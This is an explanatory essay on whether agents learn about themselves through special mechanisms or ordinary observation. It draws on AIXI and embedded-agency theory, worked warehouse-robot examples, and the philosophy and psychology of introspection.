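# Self-observation in agents: special mechanism or ordinary observation?

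## What it means for an agent to observe itself

Self-observation is any process by which an agent gets evidence about its own body, actions, computations or beliefs. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program. A person who feels her knee give way is observing herself, and so is a robot that reads its own battery gauge. The disputed question is whether self-observation requires machinery or a rule of reasoning that the agent does not use on the rest of the world, or whether the process by which it learns about other things is enough.

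Philosophers have long asked this question about people. Most since Descartes have thought that knowledge of one's own mind differs importantly from other knowledge, according to the entry *Self-Knowledge* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they agree on little about what the difference is. Theorists of artificial intelligence came to the question because their best mathematical model of a rational agent described an agent that could not include itself in its model of the world.

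### Actions, percepts and conditioning

In the standard picture, which Leike and Hutter (2015) set out in *On the Computability of AIXI*, an agent and its environment take turns. At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which is everything the environment sends it at that step. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The agent's history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history.

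The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it begins with a prior, a set of hypotheses with a starting probability (a weight) on each. After every percept it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, write in a form that amounts to this:

$$\text{new weight of } h = \text{old weight of } h \times \frac{\text{probability of the percept if } h \text{ is true}}{\text{probability of the percept over all hypotheses}}$$

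Take a warehouse robot that wonders whether its left wheel slips. It starts at 10%. The counter on the wheel then registers a metre of travel, while the floor markings that pass under the camera show only 80 centimetres. Suppose that a mismatch like this turns up 80% of the time when the wheel slips and 5% of the time when it does not. The robot's probability for a slipping wheel rises to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 64\%.$$

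A second, independent mismatch raises the probability to about 97%. The robot is conditioning, which means it treats a fact as evidence about whatever may have produced it. If it considered more hypotheses, it would assign some of the probability to an oily floor or a badly mounted camera.

Under this rule, a hypothesis that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero, whatever the agent sees. The arithmetic is the same no matter whose wheel it is, so a monitoring program that started from the same 10% and received the same readings would also arrive at 64%.

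### Four beliefs of a warehouse robot

The same robot may come to hold several kinds of belief about itself, and they are not equally easy to fit into this picture.

- "My left wheel slips" is a belief about its body. Engineers call a sensor proprioceptive if it measures the robot's own state and exteroceptive if it looks outward. Davison (2023), in *Robotics Lecture 3*, a lecture at Imperial College London, gives motor encoders and internal force sensors as examples of the first kind, and adds that a mobile robot with no outward-looking sensors moves blindly. The slipping wheel is a fair illustration, since an encoder counts turns of the wheel and a slipping wheel still turns. It took the camera to expose the fault.
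- "I just turned left" is a belief about an action, and it can mean two things. If it means that the robot sent the command to turn, the command already stands in the history and the robot has no need to look. If it means that the chassis swung round, that is a physical event like any other, and with a bad wheel it may not have happened.
- "I am 70% confident the shelf is empty" is a belief about a belief. Its subject is the robot's belief system, the part that assigns probabilities to statements and revises them. The shelf could be full and the belief would still be true.
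- "I am the robot in aisle 3" is a belief about identity, or an indexical belief, meaning one about who, where or when one is. The robot could have a perfect map of the warehouse, with a robot marked in aisle 3, and still lack it.

An agent can know its own past commands in at least three ways. It can read them from a stored record, as in Hutter's general framework, where the history lists them. A deterministic agent can instead recompute them from what it saw, as Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. An agent can also look at the result, as when a robot tells that it just turned left from where it now points. Only the third way is observation in the everyday sense.

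### Agents outside the world and inside it

The model that made self-observation a problem for AI theory is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI weighs all computable environments and plans for maximal reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give its choice of action at step $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

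The AIXI formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might describe how the environment works. $U$ is a universal computer that runs the program on a sequence of actions, and the last sum includes only programs whose output matches the observations $o$ and rewards $r$. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. The bracket adds up the rewards as far as a horizon $m$. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what it might perceive after each action, assuming it will pick the best action at each later step up to the horizon. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as learning by discarding programs that no longer agree with the history.

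AIXI itself is not among the programs. Each $q$ takes the actions as input from outside. An environment in this framework gives the probability of a percept once the actions are fixed, but it gives no probability for the actions themselves, so it is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts, as Leike and Hutter note. AIXI can therefore plan to turn left without assigning any probability to turning left.

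Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' division of mind from matter. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Soares describes the same arrangement as a wall between agent and environment with two slits, one for sensory data and one for motor signals. Demski and Garrabrant also use a video game player, whom they name Alexei. He is larger than his game, can hold every possible version of it in his head, and never has to think about himself.

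AIXI can have beliefs about some things we would call its own. If it controlled the warehouse robot, some of its programs would describe a machine with a slipping wheel, and it would learn about the wheel exactly as it learns about the shelves, because both are part of its environment. Its past commands are in its history. It doesn't need to work out which thing it is, because it is simply whatever receives the observations and issues the commands. But it can't have the third kind of belief, which would be about its own probabilities. AIXI, which holds those probabilities, is uncomputable, and every world it considers is computable, so none of those worlds contains AIXI.

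A real robot, with its processor bolted to the same chassis as its wheels, is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant call their embedded agent Emmy and list four ways she differs from Alexei. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. They warn that these differences are connected. For example, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's.

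An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, which already limits how well it can model itself. *Embedded World-Models*, a companion text by the same two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. An embedded agent therefore has to use a partial model. Soares shows how a naive shortcut can fail. In his example, a predictor considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps between one observation and the next. Working through all of them takes the predictor more than $t$ steps, so any world that contains it must also run for more than $t$ steps, and the predictor doesn't consider such worlds. It therefore gives zero probability to its own existence, and conditioning can never raise a probability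 of zero. It also loses the usual guarantee of Bayesian learning, a classic theorem restated by Meulemans and colleagues, that predictions converge on the truth if the true environment had positive probability at the start.

An embedded agent also has practical reasons to think about itself, one of which is that its thinking has physical effects. In a game that Soares devised, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. Cracking the box takes a great deal of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer shows that the agent is running too hot. The result depends on how the agent arrives at its action as well as on which action it takes. Soares argues that no environment in Hutter's framework can represent this, because those environments receive only the agent's actions.

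An agent may also need to model itself in order to predict other agents. If a second robot slows down at a crossing because it expects the first to turn left, the first can predict the second only by considering what the second expects it to do. Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on this point. Their agents hold beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with their percepts.

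One reply to Soares is that the robot lacks the right sensors. In a comment on So8res's LessWrong post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), benjyhirsch asked why the agent's observations could not carry the information about how it is embedded. A computer in the heating game might have sensors for the heat coming off its own hardware. A robot with such a sensor could learn that certain kinds of work make it hot and that heat ruins prizes. But the sensor only adds data, and Soares's complaint was about the hypotheses. If every hypothesis makes percepts depend only on actions, the agent can learn that heat tends to follow an attempt on the box, but it cannot consider that choosing the same action with less computation would have kept it cool.

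### What "special" can mean

The exchange about heat sensors depends on an ambiguity in the word "special." Calling self-observation special could be a claim about where the data come from, how the agent processes them, or what the agent comes to believe as a result.

A special channel is a source of data about the agent that no outside observer has. A special rule is a way of updating on facts about oneself that the agent doesn't use for other facts. A belief has special content if it is about oneself *as* oneself, such as "I am the robot in aisle 3" rather than "robot 7 is in aisle 3".

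An agent can have any of these without the others. Suppose the robot keeps a private log of its motor currents and feeds it to the same learning program that handles its camera images. The program learns which patterns in the log go with a slipping wheel, just as it learns which pixel patterns go with an empty shelf. The robot then has a special channel with an ordinary rule. The log is private only because of how the robot is wired. If an engineer copies it to the warehouse computer, the channel is no longer special, but the robot's reasoning does not change.

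Now suppose that every robot in the warehouse broadcasts its commands, so they all have the same data about who turned where. When robot 8 turns left, our robot infers that robot 8 probably saw an obstacle. When our robot turns left, it draws no such inference about itself, and treats the turn as something it set. The channel is public, but our robot applies a special rule to its own actions. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way.

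The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human example of a belief that is about the self only in its content. Kate believes that she wants to live in the country, because a friend whose insight she trusts has told her so. She knows that the belief is about herself, but she got it from testimony, as she might get a belief about the bus timetable. The belief is also false, since Kate really wants to live in the city.

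Kate's case also shows why we should distinguish a special channel from privileged access. Privileged access here means knowing something about oneself better than an outside observer with the same public evidence could. (The philosopher William Alston counted well over a dozen senses of the phrase.) A special channel may give the robot privileged access, but a faulty gauge that only the robot can read does not.

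Philosophers usually divide the subject differently. The encyclopedia's entry lists four accounts of what sets self-knowledge apart: it is especially secure; one gets it by a unique method; one is uniquely placed to regulate the states in question; or other people should presume that one's reports are true. The "unique method" covers both channel and rule, which are hard to separate in a human being, but an engineer can build a machine with either one alone. Content is a separate matter. The article on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar distinction between the ways we find out about ourselves and the thinking and behaviour that self-consciousness makes possible.

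### The three positions

The first position is that ordinary observation is enough for an agent to learn about itself. The agent applies the process it uses for everything else to whatever data it has. People who hold this position can accept that the robot has a private log, because they deny only that it needs a special rule or a separate faculty. The best-known version for humans is the "Theory Theory", which Nichols and Stich describe and oppose in *Reading One's Own Mind*. On that theory, people read their own minds with the same mechanism and the same body of psychological information that they use to read the minds of others.

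The second position is that an agent needs a dedicated mechanism for self-observation, because without one a general learner will miss some facts about itself or get them wrong.

On the third view, some self-knowledge is not observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Richard Moran's view that a rational person who becomes aware of a belief also asks whether it is true, and so leaves it open to change. Applied to the robot, this would mean that it reaches "I am 70% confident the shelf is empty" more by weighing the evidence about the shelf than by checking an internal measure of its confidence.

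## The case that ordinary learning is enough

A system that learns by predicting its input has a reason to learn about itself, because its actions affect some of that input. A robot whose model of the world left out its own motors would fail to predict the view from its camera every time it turned a corner. *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* gives a short version of this argument. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works mainly to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. To do this, it has to model the causes of its sensations, including the agent itself.

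That argument is convincing for the body but less so for thoughts, which affect the senses only indirectly. In *Intuitive Self-Models* (2024), a series of eight blog posts on the brain's learning algorithms, Steven Byrnes tries to build a model of the mind from the same starting point.

### From cars to thoughts about cars

Byrnes assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, learns from scratch by predicting what is about to happen. When a prediction fails, the learning algorithm adjusts its model or builds a new one to predict similar events better.

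His example is a baby who often sees cars. She first acquires a concept of a car, which helps her predict what a car will look like a moment after it comes into view. The algorithm then adjusts the model to predict when the "car" concept is about to become active, just as it adjusts the model to predict raw input from the eyes. The baby comes to expect cars when she looks at a street.

If a person could only watch the world, her concept of a car would become active only when something to do with cars had reached her senses, and every useful explanation would lie outside her head, such as the fact that cars are common on highways. But someone who can move, or even just direct her attention, also thinks of cars when none is around. It occurs to her that she might go for a drive, or she feels anxious about cars. Nothing on the street predicts these thoughts, so her learning algorithm can anticipate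 them only by modelling what goes on in her own mind. Byrnes thinks a general predictive learner and the ability to act for internal reasons are enough to give any system an incentive to model its own body and thinking, alongside trucks, shoes and birds, in the sense that such models would reduce its prediction error.

Byrnes proposes that one result of predictive learning is the idea of awareness. The cortex has limited capacity, so a person can't read health insurance documents and ponder the meaning of life at the same moment. He suggests that the predictive learner picks up this regularity and represents it as a kind of container, "awareness", which can hold other concepts.

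He does not claim that such models are accurate. He thinks, for example, that people's intuitions about free will have very little to do with how the brain works. This fits the view that self-knowledge comes from ordinary learning, which also produces useful but false models of other things. People watching a well-known animation of a dancer's silhouette see a solid figure turning in space, although the screen contains only changing flat shapes.

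The evidence for the theory is mostly its coherence. When a reader asked how anyone could tell whether it was true, Byrnes answered that he usually struggles to find even one hypothesis that fits what he knows about brains and algorithms, so one that does fit is probably broadly right. This argument is weak for anyone who can think of a second hypothesis that fits.

### A record of one's own policy

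An agent that keeps records may already have much of the data it needs for a self-model. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points this out in the course of designing safety mechanisms for hypothetical machines that match or exceed human problem-solving. After each step his agent adds an entry to an observational record $o$:

$$o_t = o_{t-1} + (s_t,\ s_{t-1},\ a_{t-1})$$

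The plus sign means "append". Each entry consists of the environment's state ($s_{t-1}$), the action the agent took in that state ($a_{t-1}$) and the state that followed ($s_t$). A learning system uses these entries to work out which state tends to follow a given state and action.

Holtman notes that another learning system could work through the same entries to find out how the agent behaves. The action in each entry came from the agent's policy $\pi$, so each entry is a sample of that policy:

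$$\pi(o_{i-1},\ s_{i-1}) = a_{i-1}$$

With enough samples, the system can construct a function $M$ that approximates $\pi$. Holtman calls this a type of learned self-knowledge. It is knowledge about the compute core, his term for the part of the agent that selects actions. In his model, as in AIXI, the physical sensors and motors are part of the environment.

Suppose the warehouse robot's log has 200 entries with the battery below 20%, and the robot headed for the charger in 190 of them. A learner that counts cases will estimate a probability of about 95% that the robot will head for the charger the next time its battery is that low. The learner would use the same counting to find that a conveyor belt jams on one run in twenty. An engineer with a copy of the log could construct the same $M$, so this method doesn't give the robot privileged access.

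$M$ can't capture everything. The policy takes the whole record as input, and the record grows at every step, so the agent never gets the same input twice. The learner has to assume that similar records lead to similar actions, which may be false just after the agent has learned something important. Some of Holtman's agents also explore by taking a random action with a fixed probability, and $M$ can give only probabilities for those actions. The log also covers only situations that have come up. If the robot's software has a fault in its fire alarm routine, and there has never been a fire alarm, the log contains no evidence of the fault. Holtman mentions $M$ only as a possibility, and none of his agents plans with it.

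### Beliefs that an actuator carries out

In Holtman's record, actions are already marked, because the designer decided which signals would count as actions. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), a forum post about large language models (LLMs), suggests how a predictor could instead learn to tell its actions from other events. The post describes a predictor connected to an actuator, which is any device that turns some of the predictor's beliefs into events in the world. The predictor has no separate list of actions, only beliefs about what will happen, some of which come true because it holds them.

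The post's example of a self-fulfilling belief is "I grab that glass of water." A person who believes she is about to grab the glass does so, whereas her belief that the sun will rise has no effect on the sun. A predictor that learns from experience should discover which of its beliefs the actuator responds to, since this helps it predict its next observation. The post therefore defines actions as a subset of the beliefs that become more likely to be true when the predictor believes them.

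It has to be a subset of self-fulfilling beliefs because the whole class is too large. A person's belief "I will be hydrated" also tends to come true, but that is because she drinks the water. An appendix to *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* picks out the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the predictor has learned about its actuator. This set excludes her belief about hydration, which doesn't help us predict what her hand will do once we know whether she believes she will grab the glass.

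It is difficult to learn from experience which beliefs affect outcomes, because a good predictor's beliefs usually come true whether or not they have any effect. If the robot expects the warehouse door to open at eight, it is usually right because it has learned the timetable. In a list of beliefs and outcomes, this looks the same as a belief producing its outcome. To tell the two apart, the learner needs cases in which its belief varies while its evidence stays the same, which some random exploration might provide. The appendix requires that the belief "flows into" the event, but does not explain how the predictor would establish the direction of flow. The post also acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model. It looks for one in logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to logical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can profit from them without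 limit, and in a related framework called belief webs.

### What the warehouse robot can learn from its log

Suppose the robot keeps a log of Holtman's kind. The log records the robot's commands and its states, which include its camera images, wheel counts, battery level and a live map that the warehouse computer sends to every robot. From this the robot can learn about its wheel, its turns and, with some luck, its position. Its confidence is harder to learn about because the log leaves out its internal probabilities.

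**"My left wheel slips."** The robot can infer this from a regular mismatch between its commands and its movement. When it tells both wheels to turn at the same speed, it covers less ground than it should and drifts to the left. The fault is probably in the wheel if this happens in every aisle, but more likely in the floor if it happens only in aisle 3. The robot could use the same method to diagnose a faulty lift.

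To check the belief "I just turned left", the robot can look up the command and compare the movement with its camera images. If it has usually turned left when an obstacle was on its right, it can also learn to predict the turn before it sends the command. This prediction is the kind of belief Holtman's $M$ would provide.

**"I am the robot in aisle 3."** Suppose the map shows eight unlabeled moving dots, and each robot can make four different moves. Ignoring the bad wheel, the robot's own dot moves as the robot commands, while any other dot matches a given command by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that a particular other dot matches five commands in a row is $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024, so the chance that any of the seven others does is below 1%. After five moves, the robot can therefore pick out the dot that follows its commands and see that this dot is in aisle 3. The method would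 fail if another robot ran the same program in an identical aisle and made the same moves. Picking out the right dot is enough for steering, though it may not fully amount to believing "that is me."

To report "I am 70% confident the shelf is empty", the robot would have to infer its confidence from its behaviour, because the log contains no probabilities. Suppose it stops to check a shelf whenever its confidence that the shelf is empty is between 40% and 80%, and otherwise drives on. A learner could find from the log that dim light and distance lead to more stops, and infer that the robot is unsure in those conditions. An onlooker could make the same inference, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own thoughts in a broadly similar way. But a stop is compatible with any confidence from 40% to 80%, so the robot can't infer from it that its confidence is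 70%.

A designer could fix this by writing the robot's probabilities into the log. The learner could then find out which images lead to a confidence of 70% and how far to trust that confidence. If the robot gave 100 shelves a 70% chance of being empty and only 55 were, it could learn that it is overconfident about shelves. The learning would still be ordinary, but it would depend on data that an onlooker doesn't have.

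### Which data the learner gets

A reader of Byrnes's series asked whether the brain's predictive algorithm receives data about what the brain itself is doing, or has to infer this from the effects on the senses, such as where the eyes are pointing. Byrnes declined to answer, partly because he did not know the complete answer and partly because the question might be relevant to dangerous AI capabilities.

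The step from cars to thoughts about cars works only if the algorithm tries to predict the activity of the "car" concept. If it does, the brain has a special channel to its own concepts, even though it applies the same rule to them as to everything else. Otherwise, the brain is like the robot that infers its confidence from its stops, and we should expect its model of its own thinking to be crude wherever a thought has no visible effect. Byrnes seems to have the channel in mind, since he describes predicting concepts as just like predicting raw input. If his argument succeeds, it shows that self-observation needs no special rule, but he may be taking a special channel for granted.

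Another reader doubted that predicting one's own thoughts would help to predict sensory input. Anticipating the "car" concept on a busy street is useful because car-shaped input is likely to follow. The reader found mixed results in some of Byrnes's other cases. When someone decides to go for a drive, she will soon see a car. When she can't remember where she left the screws, she may look for them and find them. But when she only worries about screws or feels anxious about cars, it is hard to say what sensory input the worry predicts.

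A third reader replied that the brain may run predictive learning everywhere by default. Nothing in the activity of a group of neurons marks whether its cause was inside or outside the head, so the algorithm would try to predict it either way. Predicting internal activity could even be useful. If the thought of screws regularly leads through several other thoughts to worry, the brain can learn to jump straight to the worry. This reply is reasonable, but it again assumes that the algorithm has internal activity to predict. Without that assumption, the argument still covers thoughts that lead to action, but not idle worry.

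*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* explicitly makes a similar assumption. Its predictor is "metacognising", meaning it already has beliefs about what it believes. The post offers a way for such a predictor to find out which of its beliefs work as actions, but this doesn't help a predictor that can't yet observe its beliefs.

### Modelling something as large as oneself

Byrnes grants that an agent may fail to learn a good self-model even with suitable data. When a reader asked about invertebrates, he said that many of them presumably have predictive learning algorithms and therefore an incentive to model themselves, but that a learning algorithm can fail to capture a pattern even when it has an incentive to. He also accepts that a simple model can't predict everything a big, complicated algorithm does.

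An earlier forum post, *World-models containing self-models*, was more optimistic. Its author agreed that self-modelling is a problem for uncomputable agents such as AIXI, but thought that computable agents could learn models of themselves along with the rest of the world. In the comments, he described a system of limited size that could adopt any computable hypothesis given enough evidence. Some of those hypotheses would include a model of the system itself, as precise as the evidence required.

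A commenter replied that such an agent runs for longer than it allows any of its hypotheses to run, a problem Soares had raised. An agent that considers every hypothesis up to 20 bits long needs about a million times as many steps as each hypothesis gets. The commenter added that an agent can't avoid this problem by learning to predict the world directly and leaving itself out, because some events depend on the details of its own program. For example, the robot with the faulty fire alarm routine would discover the fault only when the alarm went off.

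The author replied that he did want the agent inside the model, and that evaluating such a model would require a way to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation one hasn't carried out. He asked whether the whole difficulty might come down to how a reasoner can think about very large hypotheses, including ones that resemble itself. The commenter agreed and could not name any part of the problem that this left out.

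This exchange supports the view that ordinary learning is enough, because the difficulty it describes comes from the size of what must be predicted. A small robot would have the same difficulty predicting a separate, much larger computer. But the self is still an awkward case, because an agent's plans depend on what it will do later, whereas it can often ignore other large computations or wait for their results.

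In practice an agent can use a coarse model. In a January 2015 email in the thread *self modeling and motivated value selection*, Benja Fallenstein described an idea of Bill Hibbard's along these lines. If an agent's average score rises every time it upgrades its hardware, a model far too small to simulate the agent can still learn this relationship and predict that another upgrade will raise the score again. Likewise, the warehouse robot could learn that it delivers more parcels with a faster processor, without predicting any of its future decisions.

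A coarse model may not be enough when an agent has to predict others that are predicting it, like the robots at the crossing. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* gives the example of a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees that her opponent hasn't noticed. She plays her next move quickly and casually, since a long pause would suggest that she had something to think about. Her opponent may be reasoning about her in the same way, and each player can keep adding levels of reasoning about the other with no natural end. A reader of the post suggested that an agent should stop adding levels when the computation would be more useful elsewhere in its planning, and fill in the last level with an approximation that takes little compute. On this view, even a well-designed agent's self-model will be slightly inconsistent.

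Meulemans and colleagues extend the usual guarantee of Bayesian learning to idealised embedded agents. If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe with the agent in it, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth", then its predictions of its own actions converge on the truth along with its predictions of percepts. The result is exact and does not require the future to resemble the past.

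Having the agent predict its own actions is not enough by itself. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that does this, treating the whole history of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program, and set out to prove that the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent really occur. Meulemans and colleagues secure the grain of truth by enlarging the set of hypotheses. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. The agent uses the oracle to reason about other agents as well as itself, so it isn't a special mechanism for self-observation. But an engineer could not install one in a robot. The commenter on the forum post pointed out that an agent with a reflective oracle can look up how likely a smarter agent is to take each action, whereas a real agent would have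 to estimate this with less computing power than the smarter agent has.

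## The case for a dedicated mechanism

The warehouse robot could not learn that it was 70% confident about the shelf until a designer wrote its probabilities into the log. Some philosophers and psychologists think the human mind has a part that does this job by reading a person's thoughts and making them available to the rest of her mind. Their opponents think people work out their own thoughts much as they work out everyone else's.

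### Inner sense

The older version of the idea is that we perceive our own minds with an inner sense. The philosopher David Armstrong gave it a modern form in his 1968 book *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*. He held that the mind is the brain, and that introspection is one part of the brain scanning another. He compared introspection to our sense of where our limbs are, which has no organ that we point at things the way we point our eyes.

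If introspection is scanning, a thought and the awareness of it are separate states, and either can occur without the other. Armstrong's best-known example is a long-distance truck driver who "comes to" and realises that he was not aware of driving the last few miles. He must have seen the road, since he stayed on it, but on Armstrong's account he was not scanning his perceptions. Sydney Shoemaker objected that a rational person could not be blind to her own beliefs in this way, which is an argument that some self-knowledge is not observation.

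Inner sense needs a special channel but no special rule. Armstrong allowed that if we were connected to another person's mind, we might become aware of her thoughts as we are of our own. The channel is private only because of how it is wired, like the robot's log of its motor currents. The comparison with a scanner doesn't explain what happens to a thought after the scanner detects it.

### Copying a belief

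Nichols and Stich propose a dedicated mechanism for self-observation, which they call the Monitoring Mechanism. They assume that the mind stores beliefs and desires as representations, and they picture the beliefs as the contents of a "Belief Box". To believe that Socrates was an Athenian is to have a representation with that content in the box. The box stands for a group of states with similar causes and effects, not a place in the brain.

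When something activates the mechanism, it takes a belief that $p$ and does three things:

1. It copies the representation $p$ from the Belief Box.
2. It embeds the copy in the schema "I believe that ___".
3. It puts the result, "I believe that $p$", back in the Belief Box.

For a desire, the mechanism copies from a Desire Box and uses the schema "I desire that ___", but it still puts the result in the Belief Box, because it is a belief about a desire. It never observes the person's behaviour or infers anything. Nichols and Stich think such a mechanism would be trivial to build, and in a robot it would be. A short program could copy the entry "shelf 14 is empty, 0.7" and store "I am 70% confident that shelf 14 is empty".

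The mechanism only detects mental states. Nichols and Stich think that people reason about those states using their "theory of mind", the body of psychological information that they also apply to others. If I want ice cream and think that the corner shop sells it, the mechanism can supply the beliefs "I want ice cream" and "I believe that the corner shop sells it". To predict that I will walk to the shop, I need the same knowledge that I would use to predict what a stranger will do. Nichols and Stich also suggest, with much less confidence, that a separate and more complicated mechanism monitors perceptions.

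*The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"* (Nichols, 2000) describes a mechanism that resembles a perceptual system in some respects. It is fast, does a single job and appears early in childhood. Unlike the inner sense proposed by earlier philosophers, it does not identify a belief by how the belief feels.

The Monitoring Mechanism needs a special channel because it reads the contents of the boxes. It also needs a special rule. When the robot gets a camera image, it calculates how probable that image would be under each of its hypotheses, but the Monitoring Mechanism does not check its input against anything. An engineer could remove the special rule by treating the copied entry as one more sensor reading that might be wrong.

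Peters (2018), in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief*, points out that Nichols and Stich do not explain how the mechanism determines which box its copy came from. It has to do this to produce a true report, because a person can believe that the shelf is empty, suppose it for the sake of argument, or doubt it. Nichols and Stich might answer that each box has its own copier, since they allow for a set of mechanisms. That would work in a computer, where beliefs and suppositions can have separate files. It is harder to apply to a brain, because the boxes are not places there, and a copier would need some physical difference between a belief and a supposition to respond to.

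The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed such a difference, namely that each type of mental state has a characteristic pattern of neural activity. Peters replies that something would still have to connect the pattern to the judgement "I believe this". A person thinking about the shelf is aware only of the shelf, so it is unclear how she could learn the connection.

### One faculty for all minds

The opposing tradition starts with Gilbert Ryle, who argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that we find out about ourselves in much the same ways as we find out about other people, and that we know ourselves better mainly because we are always in our own company. In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea into self-perception theory, which holds that a person whose inner cues are weak infers her attitudes from what she does and the circumstances. If someone asks her whether she likes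 brown bread, she may reason that she must, since she is always eating it.

Bem tested the theory on an experiment in which students did a dull task and were then paid either 1 or 20 dollars to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. The students who got 1 dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got 20. Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the ratings, and their guesses followed the same pattern. The students could therefore have reached their ratings by observing themselves, but the match does not show that they did, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) similarly argues that later studies used a confounded test when they took similarity between participants and observers as evidence about whether people have access to their own thinking.

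According to the "Theory Theory", people use their theory of mind for themselves as well as others. The theory does not specify what information they apply it to, and Nichols and Stich argue that every possible answer raises problems. If people have only their own visible behaviour and background knowledge to go on, the theory cannot explain how they report silent thoughts. In one study that Nichols and Stich cite, participants saw two letters, such as R and P, and had to say whether these were in alphabetical order. To an onlooker they would have appeared to be sitting still, but they reported running through part of the alphabet in their heads, and the number of letters they reported matched how long they took to answer.

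Someone who thinks we use a theory of mind to detect our own mental states could add a private source of information. The psychologist Alison Gopnik wrote of a "Cartesian buzz", a vague awareness of inner activity, but Nichols and Stich cannot see how anyone could learn from a buzz that she wants to spend Christmas in Paris. If the private source is the contents of the Belief Box, they argue, the theory of mind is no longer needed.

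Carruthers proposes a private source between a buzz and the belief itself. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...*, he argues that people have direct access only to sensory material, which includes inner speech and mental images as well as what they see and hear. A single "mindreading" faculty interprets this material. When someone says to herself "fees should not go up", the faculty attributes a belief to her, much as it would attribute one to a friend who said the words aloud. This can explain the alphabet study, since the participants could have heard the letters in inner speech. Peters points out that it also avoids the problem of the boxes, because the faculty never detects the belief itself.

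A commentator on Carruthers's essay objected that inner speech is evidence of belief only if a person usually believes what she says to herself. To check this, she would seem to need some other access to her beliefs. Carruthers could reply that she learns from other people that assertions usually express beliefs, and then applies this to herself. She would be assuming that she resembles them, which is reasonable, but she could not confirm it independently.

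Self-knowledge feels direct, which is surprising if it is interpretation. Carruthers suggests that the mindreading faculty has a built-in shortcut of assuming that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it. The shortcut makes it faster to interpret people who talk about their own minds. When people apply it to themselves, it leaves no room for doubt, so they rarely notice that they are interpreting.

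Carruthers's account therefore needs a special channel but no special rule. According to Rimkevičius's dissertation *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will* (2019), which defends the account, Carruthers accepts that people have extra evidence about themselves but leaves open whether this makes them more reliable about their own attitudes than about other people's. Carruthers thus agrees with Nichols and Stich that a person has data no onlooker has. They disagree about whether those data include her beliefs or only signs from which she must infer them.

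### Mistaken explanations

The best-known evidence against introspection comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When the experimenters asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone who was asked about it directly denied that it had mattered.

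Nichols and Stich accept such findings because they see the errors as failures of reasoning. The shopper knows which pair she prefers but is wrong about what caused the preference, which she needs a theory of how minds work to explain. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends introspection against the stocking study, arguing that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to access.

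Some of the evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson also described people who tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a pill that supposedly caused palpitations, and who then denied that the pill had affected them. The original 1966 article does not report those denials, which Nisbett and Wilson took from unpublished data. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. Other critics reanalysed a related study by Nisbett and a colleague and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their thinking. In 2002, Wilson conceded that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

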